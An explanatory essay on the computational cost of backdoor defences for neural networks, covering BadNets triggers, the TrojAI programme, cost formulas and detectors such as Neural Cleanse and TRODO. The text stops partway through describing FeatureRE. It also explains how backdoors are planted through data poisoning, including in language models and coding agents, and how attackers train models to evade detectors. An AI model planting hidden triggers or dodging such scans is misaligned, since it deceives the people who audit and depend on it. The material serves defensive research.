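# The computational cost of defending neural networks against backdoors

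## Backdoors, triggers and what a defender can reach

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Researchers also use the word "trojan", and *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses both words for the same attack. The behaviour can stay hidden because it is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A large network has billions of weights, and no one can reliably tell by inspecting them what the network will do on an untested input.

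Backdoors became a practical worry because training is expensive. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the first work on backdoors in image classifiers, noted that training often took weeks on many graphics processors (GPUs), so many users outsourced it to a cloud provider or started from a model that someone else had trained. Two days before the 2017 deadline of the field's largest conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 GPUs reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible. A user who outsources training or downloads a model receives weights that the supplier could have tampered with. Defences against tampering also require computation, and the users who need them often could not afford to train the model themselves.

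### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from the same work, in which Gu and colleagues trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They poisoned part of the training data with images that had a false label and showed a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The yellow square was the trigger, and the speed-limit sign was the target class, meaning the output the attacker wants for inputs that contain the trigger. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

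Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs that receive the target class) ÷ (all triggered inputs tested)

Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small pictures of a bomb and of a flower as triggers, and compared all three networks with one they had trained without a backdoor.

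| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate (stop sign to speed limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb as trigger | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower as trigger | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A successful defence lowers the attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Both figures vary with the task. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses, and measured 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. A backdoor in a speech-recognition network succeeded only 77% of the time.

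Some attackers have no target class and only want the model to fail. For these attacks, Liu and colleagues define the success rate as 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs). Their traffic-sign network had 85% clean accuracy and a success rate of 99.2%, which implies that it classified less than 1% of triggered signs correctly.

An attacker doesn't need to poison much of the training data. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. The share can be far smaller for language models. Zhang (2026) reports in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoning 0.1% of the training text was enough to plant a backdoor in models that otherwise behaved normally.

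### Why ordinary testing misses the backdoor

A careful user does check a model before using it. The usual method is to keep back a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that the trainer never sees, and to accept the model only if its accuracy on that set reaches some threshold *a*\*. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the user accepts the trained network *F* if

A(*F*, *D*valid) ≥ *a*\*

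where A is accuracy and *D*valid is the validation set. The test places a condition on the network's behaviour on the examples in *D*valid and on nothing else. If none of them carries the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the result.

A larger validation set of ordinary images does not help either. In the digit experiment, one trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The researchers had checked that this corner was dark in all the ordinary images, so no number of them would have activated the backdoor. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and in some cases slightly below it.

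The traffic-sign results contain a hint of the backdoor that average accuracy doesn't show. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. Someone with an honestly trained network for comparison might have noticed the fall, but a user who could train one would have had little reason to outsource the training. Low accuracy on one class is also weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary bad training has the same effect.

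Testing is even harder for language models, because the trigger may be any phrase and the hidden behaviour may be any kind of text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and concludes that a useful detector must work without assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

### What the defender holds

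Defences differ mainly in the access they require. A defender with white-box access can read the weights and compute gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input value or a weight changes very slightly. Gradients can guide the search for a trigger. A defender with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and has to search without gradients, by trying candidate triggers and observing the outputs.

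A defender may meet a suspect model in four situations.

| Situation | Data | Weights and gradients | Outputs | Control of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted training data | The full training set, possibly poisoned | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Training outsourced to a provider | The defender's own clean training set | Yes, once the provider returns the model | Yes | None |
| Downloaded checkpoint | At most a small clean sample | Yes | Yes | None |
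| Model behind an interface | Only what the defender collects | No | Yes, query by query | None |

A defender with untrusted training data has the most options. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that the attacker in this setting controls only the dataset, while the defender can clean the data, change the training procedure or alter the finished model. However, this defender may have nothing trustworthy to compare with. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a defender who has no additional samples and does not know whether the dataset is poisoned.

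When a provider does the training, the user sends it a clean dataset and a description of the network and gets weights back. The provider, or an intruder on its platform, may have changed the data or the training procedure. According to *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), the user cannot control the training but can modify the returned model and still has the clean dataset. Having that dataset is a considerable help if the user wants to retrain the model.

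Researchers often call this arrangement machine learning as a service (MLaaS). The term covers both providers who train a model and return the weights, giving the customer white-box access, and providers who keep the model and sell only its predictions, giving the customer black-box access. Liu and colleagues designed their defence for customers who receive the weights, so it does not carry over to those who only buy predictions.

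A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and public repositories offer many checkpoints for download. A defender can inspect and change everything in the file but usually has no access to the training data. Adapting the model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for an equivalent network without the backdoor, but only 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

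In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious commands. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft had not seen attackers use a related method of tampering with weights, but it advised users to compare each checkpoint with the original model it descends from. This requires a trusted original, which not every defender has.

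A defender who can reach a model only through an interface can work only with its inputs and outputs, and cannot prune or retrain it because the weights sit on another company's servers. Even Microsoft's scanner for language models, which computes no gradients, needs the model files and so does not work on these models. Rented models are therefore the hardest case, and the customer typically also pays for each query.

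Researchers make different assumptions about how much clean data a defender has. *SoK* (2025), a review of how the field evaluates its defences, assumes a trusted set of benign examples in every situation it considers. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) assumes full access to the model and a clean sample of about 1%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* assumes the defender has no clean data. The assumption affects both whether a defence is feasible and how much work it requires, because collecting and checking a clean sample adds work beyond the reported computing time.

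### The families of defence

Trigger inversion starts from the trained model and reconstructs a candidate trigger by search or optimisation. Weight inspection looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters, often using reference models that the defender knows to be clean or backdoored. Input filtering runs while the model is in service, and either rejects inputs that seem to carry a trigger or alters them to destroy the trigger. Retraining and repair change the model itself. For example, the method of Liu and colleagues removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then briefly trains the rest on clean data.

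Trigger inversion and weight inspection are mostly used for detection, which helps the defender decide whether to trust a model. Filtering and repair are used for mitigation, which aims to make a suspect model safe to use. A detector can miss a backdoor. Repair usually reduces clean accuracy, and this loss brings no benefit if the model was never backdoored.

### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on detection comes from one US government programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in February 2019 and began work in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes the original aim as detecting whether someone had tampered with a model. An extension in 2022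 added mitigation.

The TrojAI programme assumed that a third party builds the model and that the buyer must judge it on delivery. It concentrated on defences that work on a finished model because buyers often see little or none of the training data. Its results apply mainly to white-box access, since the buyer has the weights.

Research teams submitted detectors as self-contained software packages to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST ran each detector on models that the teams had never seen, in an isolated virtual machine with ten processor cores, 128 GB of memory and one GPU. This kept people from solving the problem by hand and required detectors to run unattended on fixed hardware, which is closer to how a buyer would use them than a demonstration in their inventors' laboratory.

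For these tests the programme trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. They range from tiny networks for security tasks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The testers tried to give the models high accuracy and some resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a network even if it has no backdoor. Otherwise a detector might have scored well by spotting badly trained or fragile models, and false alarms of this kind were a problem throughout the programme.

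TrojAI's collection contains 6,790 image classifiers and 6,882 models for older language tasks such as sentiment classification. Its three rounds on large language models contain only 194 models between them, about 1% of the total, but these take up a quarter of the storage. TrojAI therefore provides much more evidence about small networks than about the models that need the most computation to examine.

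The even split between clean and backdoored models is convenient for an experiment, but a buyer is unlikely to encounter it. Suppose that a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models are backdoored, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one model in a thousand is backdoored, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The true proportion is unknown, but Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's methods, when applied to models from public repositories, had not identified any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

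## How the cost of a defence is counted

A defence can need computation before it meets any suspect model, each time it checks a model, and each time a model in service receives an input. The set-up cost, A, covers one-off work such as training reference models. The per-model cost, b, covers the examination or repair of one model. The per-input cost, c, is the work that the defence adds to answering one input. For a defender who checks M models, which together serve N inputs, the total is

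total cost = A + M·b + N·c

Set-up often takes a lot of computation because many defences rely on auxiliary networks. *SoK* notes that defenders often have to train these from scratch, which may be unrealistic for large models or datasets. The total per-input computation can start small, but it grows for as long as the model is in use. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80–90% of machine-learning work is inference, or running trained models. If inference makes up that share of a user's computation, a defence that doubles the computation per input would raise the total by 80–90%.

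### The forward-pass equivalent

Comparing A, b and c requires a common unit. One forward pass, the calculation that turns one input into an output, counts as 1 forward-pass equivalent. A gradient step on one example counts as about 3. It consists of a forward pass followed by a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how the error depends on each weight.

The factor of 3 comes from the arithmetic of a single layer. *TESSERA v2* (2026) sets it out for a dense layer with *n* weights, counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications:

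- The forward pass multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2*n* operations.
- The backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the layer's input, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. This takes another 2*n*.
- The backward pass also computes the gradient with respect to the weights, which takes 2*n* more.

The total is 6*n*, three times the forward pass alone.

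In real networks, this ratio can be higher or lower. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI found that a backward pass takes between one and three times as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient step takes between 2 and 4 equivalents. The ratio is lowest when most of the computation is in the first layer, because training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the original input. It is highest when a network made of dense layers trains on very small batches, because the work of updating the weights is then spread over few examples. Deep networks with large batches have a ratio close to two. Measurements with a profiler, a tool that counts operations as a program runs, agreed with the theory, although the profiler missed some operations and counted others twice.

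Trigger inversion changes the candidate trigger and leaves the network's weights fixed. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) gives compute formulas for networks with some weights frozen, in which the weight-gradient term shrinks as training updates fewer weights. With all the weights frozen, a gradient step takes closer to 2 forward-pass equivalents than 3. Counting 3 for each step of a trigger search may therefore overstate its compute by up to half, which matters little when defences differ by factors of a thousand.

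### Two training runs as yardsticks

A full training run is a natural standard of comparison, since a defence that costs more than training the model again makes sense only if the defender can't do that. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so the cost of a run is

training cost = 3 × (number of examples) × (number of epochs)

Most tests of backdoor defences use CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images, and training on them for 100 epochs takes 3 × 50,000 × 100 = 15 million equivalents. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and training on them for 90 epochs takes 3 × 1.28 million × 90, or about 346 million equivalents.

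These runs are examples, and actual schedules vary. A pass also takes more arithmetic in a larger network. ImageNet models usually process larger images with larger networks, so the two runs differ in total arithmetic by more than a factor of 23.

Retraining a CIFAR-10 model on 2,500 clean images for 10 epochs takes 75,000 forward-pass equivalents, or 0.5% of the computation in the original training run. A filter that adds 100 forward passes to every input uses as much computation as the original training run after 150,000 inputs.

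For language models the length of the text matters too, and researchers usually count FLOPs directly. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) states the usual rule for a model with *P* parameters that processes *T* tokens, the word fragments into which such models divide text:

forward pass ≈ 2*PT*  backward pass ≈ 4*PT*  gradient step ≈ 6*PT*

A model with 9 billion parameters, the size of the largest in the TrojAI programme, needs about 18 trillion operations to process a text of 1,000 tokens once and 54 trillion for a gradient step. The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Some newer designs send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters are counted. The rule also leaves out some of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another. *Performance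 Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that this work involves no parameters, so counting parameters misses it. The omitted work is usually small, but it grows with the square of the text's length.

### When an efficient defence is expensive

Suppose, using invented figures, that three defences protect CIFAR-10 models of the same design. The first trains 100 reference models, which takes the equivalent of 1.5 billion forward passes, and can then check any suspect model with 1,000 forward passes. The second needs no set-up but searches each model for a trigger with a million gradient steps, equivalent to 3 million forward passes. The third is a filter that needs no set-up or per-model computation but adds 100 forward passes to each input. Which defence takes the least compute depends on how many models the user checks and how many inputs those models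 process.

| Use | Reference models | Trigger search | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model serving 10,000 inputs | 1.5 billion | 3 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 models serving 10,000 inputs each | 1.51 billion | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| One model serving 1 billion inputs | 1.5 billion | 3 million | 100 billion |

Each defence takes the least compute in one row and the most in another. A filter takes little compute when a researcher tests it on 10,000 images, but a company with a popular product would use about 6,700 times as much compute on filtering as on training the model. The reference models seem to take too much compute for a single check, but they suit a repository that screens thousands of uploads, as long as the uploads resemble the models the detector learned from.

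Dehghani and colleagues warn that authors may misrepresent a method's efficiency, perhaps without realising it, by reporting only the measures that favour it. They also reject the common claim that a new method performs almost as well as an old one with a fraction of the training compute. Researchers may not have tuned the old method to use less compute, and it might have done better if they had put the same effort into it. The same objection applies when researchers run an older defence at its default settings and claim that their new one is faster.

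### Costs that a count of passes misses

Defences that do the same amount of computation can differ greatly in latency, the time a user waits for an answer. Suppose a filter needs 100 forward passes for each input and one pass takes 10 milliseconds. If each pass depends on the result of the previous one, the user waits one second. If the filter can prepare all 100 altered copies of the input in advance, a GPU with enough spare capacity can process them together in little more time than a single copy. The computation is 100 forward-pass equivalents either way, but processing the copies together takes more memory.

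Less arithmetic doesn't guarantee a faster answer. Dehghani and colleagues describe sparse networks, in which many weights are zero. Skipping those weights can cut the theoretical number of operations by several orders of magnitude, but it does not speed up the networks by as much, because current hardware handles scattered weights poorly and spends much of its time fetching data from memory. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also reports that operation counts often fail to predict real efficiency. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares hardware for inference by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic speed.

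Running time is therefore the better guide to how long users will wait and often to how much they will pay. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the bill for rented hardware is proportional to training time. However, a time measured on one machine is of little use for predicting the time on another. *SoK* recommends that researchers report a defence's running time beside that of the undefended model on identical hardware, but few do.

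A defender may not have enough memory to run a defence at all. A GPU that can serve a large model may still be too small to search it for triggers, because a gradient step needs more memory than a forward pass. The machine must keep each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them. A defender who is short of memory can discard these results and compute them again. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) estimates that training this way takes 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, so a gradient step takes as much computation as 4 forward passes instead of 3.

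A customer with black-box access usually pays by the query, so the number of queries matters more to them than the computation each one takes. The interface may also limit the rate of queries, so a defence that needs thousands of them can be slow even if the model answers each one quickly.

Defences also differ in the clean data they need, which a count of operations does not include. The software toolkit BackdoorMBTI lists the inputs each of its defences needs. STRIP, an input filter, needs the suspect model and a clean dataset. Activation clustering, which looks for poisoned training examples, needs the poisoned data as well. Anti-backdoor learning, a method of training safely on poisoned data, needs no separate clean set. For a defender without trusted examples, gathering them could take longer than running STRIP. *SoK* calls it unrealistic to expect someone who downloads a public model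 to have the original clean training data, and suggests that defences should work with new examples of the same kind.

### Complexity as a cost

Someone also has to install a defence and keep it working. Companies that regularly train models use a pipeline, an automated series of programs that prepares the data, trains the model and puts it into service. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) tabulates the changes that published defences require to such a pipeline and the settings they add. Most of these defences act during training. The exceptions are UNICORN, which reconstructs triggers, and SCan, which changes how the finished model runs.

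| Defence | Changes data processing | Changes training | Changes inference | What the defence adds | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | Yes | Yes | – | Two training stages; isolation of suspect data with a batch size of 1 | Loss threshold, isolation rate, ratio of early to later training |
| Decoupling the training process | Yes | Yes | – | Unsupervised and semi-supervised stages with their own data processing | Settings for both stages, custom network designs, percentage of data to filter |
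| FrieNDs | Yes | Yes | – | A search for the largest perturbation of every training input; custom data augmentation | Type of norm, starting epoch, search settings, type and settings of noise |
| Incompatibility clustering | Yes | Yes | – | A custom method of splitting the data; a vote on each input | Expansion and momentum factors, annealing schedule, estimated poisoning rate |
| RAB | Yes | Yes | – | An ensemble of 1,000 models; noise on inputs; certification during evaluation | Size of the robustness bound, noise settings, number of models |
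| SCan | – | – | Yes | A five-step method that builds two further models | Number of steps for each model, anomaly threshold |
| UNICORN | Yes | – | – | Two additional models; optimisation of four objectives; 744 lines of code | Number of search steps, settings for each objective, designs and training settings of both models |

Some of these changes also add computation that can be easy to miss in a method's description. Anti-backdoor learning handles examples one at a time when it isolates suspect data, which is slower than using large batches even if the number of passes stays the same. RAB's ensemble of 1,000 models takes a lot of computation by any measure. If each model needed a CIFAR-10 run of the size worked out above, the ensemble would require 15 billion equivalents.

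Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that engineers outside major companies will not adopt defences that need substantial changes to their pipelines. These engineers would have to compare dozens of research papers, rebuild the pipeline around one method, and start again if it interfered with normal training. They would also be guarding against a kind of attack that, as of 2023, was not publicly known to have happened to any model in commercial use. The conjecture is plausible, but the table records only which stages change, not how many hours the changes take. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were also proposing an alternative that leaves the pipeline alone, which gave them a reason to stress the burden of other methods.

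*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) describes a less intrusive training-time defence, which plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own. This backdoor is designed to respond to poisoned examples and suppress the attacker's backdoor. The defence changes only the data preparation, and standard training follows. But the defender must first find a small set of suspect examples using a separate detection method, which requires its own computation and settings.

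### Why tuning multiplies the other costs

Each extra setting needs a value, and the defender usually finds a good one by trying several. If a trial repeats the set-up and then tests the defence on *m* models and *n* inputs, *t* trials cost

tuning cost = *t* × (A + *m*·b + *n*·c)

Tuning a defence's settings takes computation in addition to that needed to use the defence afterwards. The number of trials grows quickly with the number of settings. Three settings with four candidate values each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and a fourth would give 256. If each trial involves a full training run, 64 trials take 960 million equivalents at the CIFAR-10 scale and about 22 billion at the ImageNet scale. Trying five noise levels for RAB would mean training 5,000 models.

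Some settings depend on facts that the defender doesn't have. Incompatibility clustering requires an estimate of the poisoning rate, but a defender who knew that rate would already know whether an attack had taken place. With only clean models, a defender also can't measure how well a setting stops backdoors, so tuning may require planting backdoors in test models, which adds training. *SoK* found that the performance of defences depended strongly on the network's design and the dataset, so defenders have reason to repeat the tuning for each new kind of model.

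Search tools can reduce the number of full trials by abandoning unpromising ones early, but early results can mislead. Dehghani and colleagues show an image classifier that learned faster at first with a low value for weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. By the end of training, a higher value had produced the better model, so a defender who stopped both runs early would have picked the wrong one.

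Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method leaves the training program unchanged and relies entirely on tuning ordinary training settings to make a model less likely to learn a backdoor. The engineer first finds settings that give good accuracy, then trains the model with different amounts of deliberately poisoned data to find the share at which it learns a simple test backdoor. For one CIFAR-10 model, this share was 0.006% of the training set, or three images. The engineer then searches for settings that balance accuracy against resistance, and measures the improvement with another series of training runs. With the chosen settings, an attack needed three to five times as much poisoned data, and accuracy fell slightly.

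This approach saves engineering work but requires more computation, since ordinary tuning would stop after the initial search. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest keeping the initial search short and increasing the share of poisoned data exponentially from one test to the next, so that fewer training runs cover the range. An engineer who retrains the model later can reuse the measured resistance and skip the initial search.

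## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

Trigger inversion relies on the fact that a backdoor lets one small change to almost any image produce the target class. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest alteration that makes the model assign images from all other classes to it. If one class needs a much smaller alteration than the others, it is probably an attacker's target. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for image classifiers, and many later detectors either keep its structure or try to avoid the computation it requires. The method needs white-box access to the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images.

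### How Neural Cleanse works

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern, Δ, is a full-sized image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask, *m*, holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image *x* at that point:

altered image = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

A pixel with a mask value of 0 keeps its colour, and a pixel with a value of 1 takes the pattern's colour. These two values are enough to represent a sticker, but allowing values in between lets the defender use gradients to adjust the mask in small steps.

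For each candidate target class *y*, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss = ℓ(*y*, *f*(altered image)) + λ·|*m*|

Here *f* is the model, ℓ is its classification error when *y* is treated as the correct class, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The first term falls as the model assigns more images to *y*, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. Without the second term, the search could succeed for any class by covering the whole image with a picture of something in that class. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the clean images.

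At each step, the program applies the candidate trigger to a batch of clean images, runs them through the model, computes the gradients and adjusts the mask and pattern slightly.

After one search per class, the defender has a list of mask sizes and must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse measures the spread of the sizes by their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A few extreme values hardly affect it. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

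anomaly index = |mask size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender treats a class as a target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 12, 62, 70, 74, 78, 82, 85, 90, 95 and 104. The median is 80 and the MAD is 10. The class with a mask of 12 has an index of 68 ÷ 14.8, or about 4.6, so it counts as a target. The next smallest mask, 62, has an index of only 1.2.

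Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same models. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones had an index below 2. The test was less reliable at identifying the target. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it found the right person but also flagged 23 others.

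The reconstructed trigger is often smaller than the attacker's. For one face-recognition model, the attacker's trigger had a mask size of 3,481, while the search found a trigger of size 311 in a different part of the image. The smaller trigger exposes the same backdoor, so the difference does not matter for detection, but it can matter when a defender uses the reconstructed trigger to remove the backdoor.

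### The cost of one search per class

Each step of a search takes one gradient step on every image in the batch, so the computation is

search cost = classes × steps × batch size × 3

With 1,000 steps and a batch of 32 images, one search takes 96,000 forward-pass equivalents. The following figures are illustrations, not measurements, of how this grows compared with the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training runs described above.

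| What the defender searches | Searches | Forward-pass equivalents | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 10 | 960,000 | 6% of the CIFAR-10 run |
| 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 96 million | 28% of the ImageNet run |
| All ordered pairs of 1,000 classes | 999,000 | 95.9 billion | 277 times the ImageNet run |

Because the weights stay fixed, the true figures could be up to a third lower. Settings also vary. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compares several inversion methods, ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs with 1% of the training images. If each class gets 100 passes over those 500 images, the total is 1.5 million equivalents, or 10% of the CIFAR-10 run.

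The third row of the table applies to backdoors that work only on some classes of input, such as a sticker that changes the label only of stop signs. No small trigger then works on all images, so the ordinary search may miss the backdoor. The defender has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. Wang and colleagues detected such a backdoor in a digit classifier, which has only 90 such pairs. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could replace the extra factor of *N*, the number of classes, with log *N*, but left its evaluation to future work. With logarithms to base 2, that would reduce the computation for 1,000 classes to about 2.8 times that of the ImageNet run.

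In these measurements, the size of the network mattered as much as the number of classes. On an Nvidia Titan X GPU, scanning a model that recognizes 1,283 people took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total. A full scan of larger face-recognition models, with 2,622 people, could take up to 17 days. These models had only about twice as many classes, but each class took up to nine minutes because the networks had 16 layers and worked on images with about 19 times as many pixels.

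An attacker can also make the defender repeat the work by planting several triggers for the same target class. Wang and colleagues planted nine in a traffic-sign classifier, each a white square in a different position. One run of the method found and repaired only one of them. Three rounds of detection and repair brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%, but took roughly three times the computation of a single round.

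Some attacks defeat the outlier test no matter how long the search runs. In the traffic-sign classifier, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels needed masks about as large as those of uninfected classes. The test also became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered the trigger for every infected class, but too many masks were small for any to count as an outlier.

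### Spending less on unlikely classes

Most of the computation in a full scan goes into refining triggers for classes that no backdoor targets. Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds an approximate trigger within its first few steps and spends the rest refining it. Their faster variant runs all the searches together, ranks the classes by mask size after each step, and stops when the set of 100 classes with the smallest masks has become fairly stable. It then completes the search for those 100 classes, and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes.

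On the model that recognizes 1,283 people, the short searches took 35 minutes and the 200 full ones took 44 minutes, for a total of 1.3 hours, 75% less than the full scan. The variant found the right target with almost the same anomaly index (3.92, compared with 3.91) and wrongly flagged 9 classes instead of 23. However, the short searches still cover every class, so their running time grows with the number of classes.

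Two later detectors, ABS and K-Arm, also try to identify promising classes before searching thoroughly. ABS, short for artificial brain stimulation, changes the activation of individual neurons and looks for any that strongly favour one class whatever the input. It then searches for triggers that activate those neurons. This assumes that a few neurons carry the backdoor. K-Arm is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses which of several slot machines to keep playing. It gives every class some optimisation steps, then gives most of the rest to the classes that look most promising so far. This saves computation if the target class stands out early.

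### Scanning without a loop over classes

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, avoid the loop. Their detector, TRODO, uses images unlike those the model was trained on. A clean classifier should have low confidence in its predictions for such images. The researchers argue that planting a backdoor distorts the boundaries between classes and leaves "blind spots", where the model classifies these images with high confidence.

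TRODO starts by heavily distorting a set of images, either clean training examples or, if the defender has none, pictures from an unrelated public dataset. For each image, it records the probability that the model assigns to its top class. It then takes ten gradient steps to alter the image, within a fixed limit, to raise this probability as much as possible. The average rise is the model's score. A high score suggests a backdoor, because the blind spots make it easy to raise the model's confidence.

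TRODO's ten gradient steps take about 30 forward-pass equivalents per image, so a scan with 1,000 images would take about 30,000, however many classes the model has. Before scanning, the defender also needs a clean model to choose the limit on alterations and the score that counts as suspicious. Because TRODO alters each image separately, it gives the defender less information than a trigger search, revealing neither the trigger nor the target class.

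Mirzaei and colleagues compared detectors on image classifiers released by the TrojAI programme, running every detector on one RTX 3090 GPU. One of the detectors, TABOR, adds constraints to the Neural Cleanse search to exclude oversized and noisy triggers. The table gives each detector's accuracy and average time per model for three of the programme's rounds. About half the models had backdoors, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

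| Detector | Round 0 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75.1%, 574 s | –, over 23,000 s | –, over 20,000 s |
| TABOR | 82.8%, 974 s | 56.2%, over 29,000 s | 58.3%, over 32,000 s |
| ABS | 70.3%, 482 s | 62.0%, 1,378 s | 76.3%, 443 s |
| K-Arm | 91.3%, 262 s | 76.0%, 1,743 s | 82.0%, 1,581 s |
| TRODO | 86.2%, 152 s | 78.1%, 107 s | 82.8%, 118 s |

Between rounds 0 and 2, Neural Cleanse became at least 40 times slower and K-Arm about 7 times slower, while TRODO became slightly faster. A repository screening 1,000 models like those in round 2 would need at least 266 days on one GPU with Neural Cleanse, 20 days with K-Arm and 30 hours with TRODO.

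TRODO's advantage on these models is mainly speed. K-Arm was more accurate in rounds 0, 1 and 3, and TRODO led only narrowly in rounds 2 and 4. In round 11, the latest in the comparison, TRODO's accuracy fell to 61.3% and its time rose to 984 seconds per model. The researchers ran all the detectors themselves, so these scores are not from the teams' own submissions to NIST's tests.

An attacker who knows about TRODO can also train a model to score lower. Mirzaei and colleagues tried this on their own collection of models, adding a term to the training loss that reduces the rise in confidence. For backdoors that send each class to a different wrong class, TRODO's detection accuracy fell from 87.5% to 75.9%.

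### Triggers that change the whole image

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels. The WaNet attack breaks this assumption by warping the whole image very slightly. The warp shifts pixels instead of adding a pattern, so it changes the colours differently in each image, and no small, fixed pattern can reproduce it.

Defenders have responded by searching in feature space, meaning among the values that a network's inner layers compute from the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues developed a method of this kind, FeatureRE, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022). They assume that the features representing the trigger vary independently of those representing the rest of the image. Triggered images should then have nearly the same values on some set of neurons, whatever else they show. If *a* stands for the feature values, *m* for a mask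 that selects the neurons and *t* for the trigger's values, the condition is

*m*·*a* = *m*·*t*

This equation describes a hyperplane, the equivalent in many dimensions of a flat surface. FeatureRE searches for the hyperplane and at the same time trains an auxiliary network, of a type called a U-Net, to turn ordinary images into triggered ones. Three constraints guide the search:

- The altered image must stay close to the original.
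- The selected features must vary little between altered images.
- The mask must select a limited number of features.

If the reconstructed trigger then succeeds on more than 80% of inputs, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

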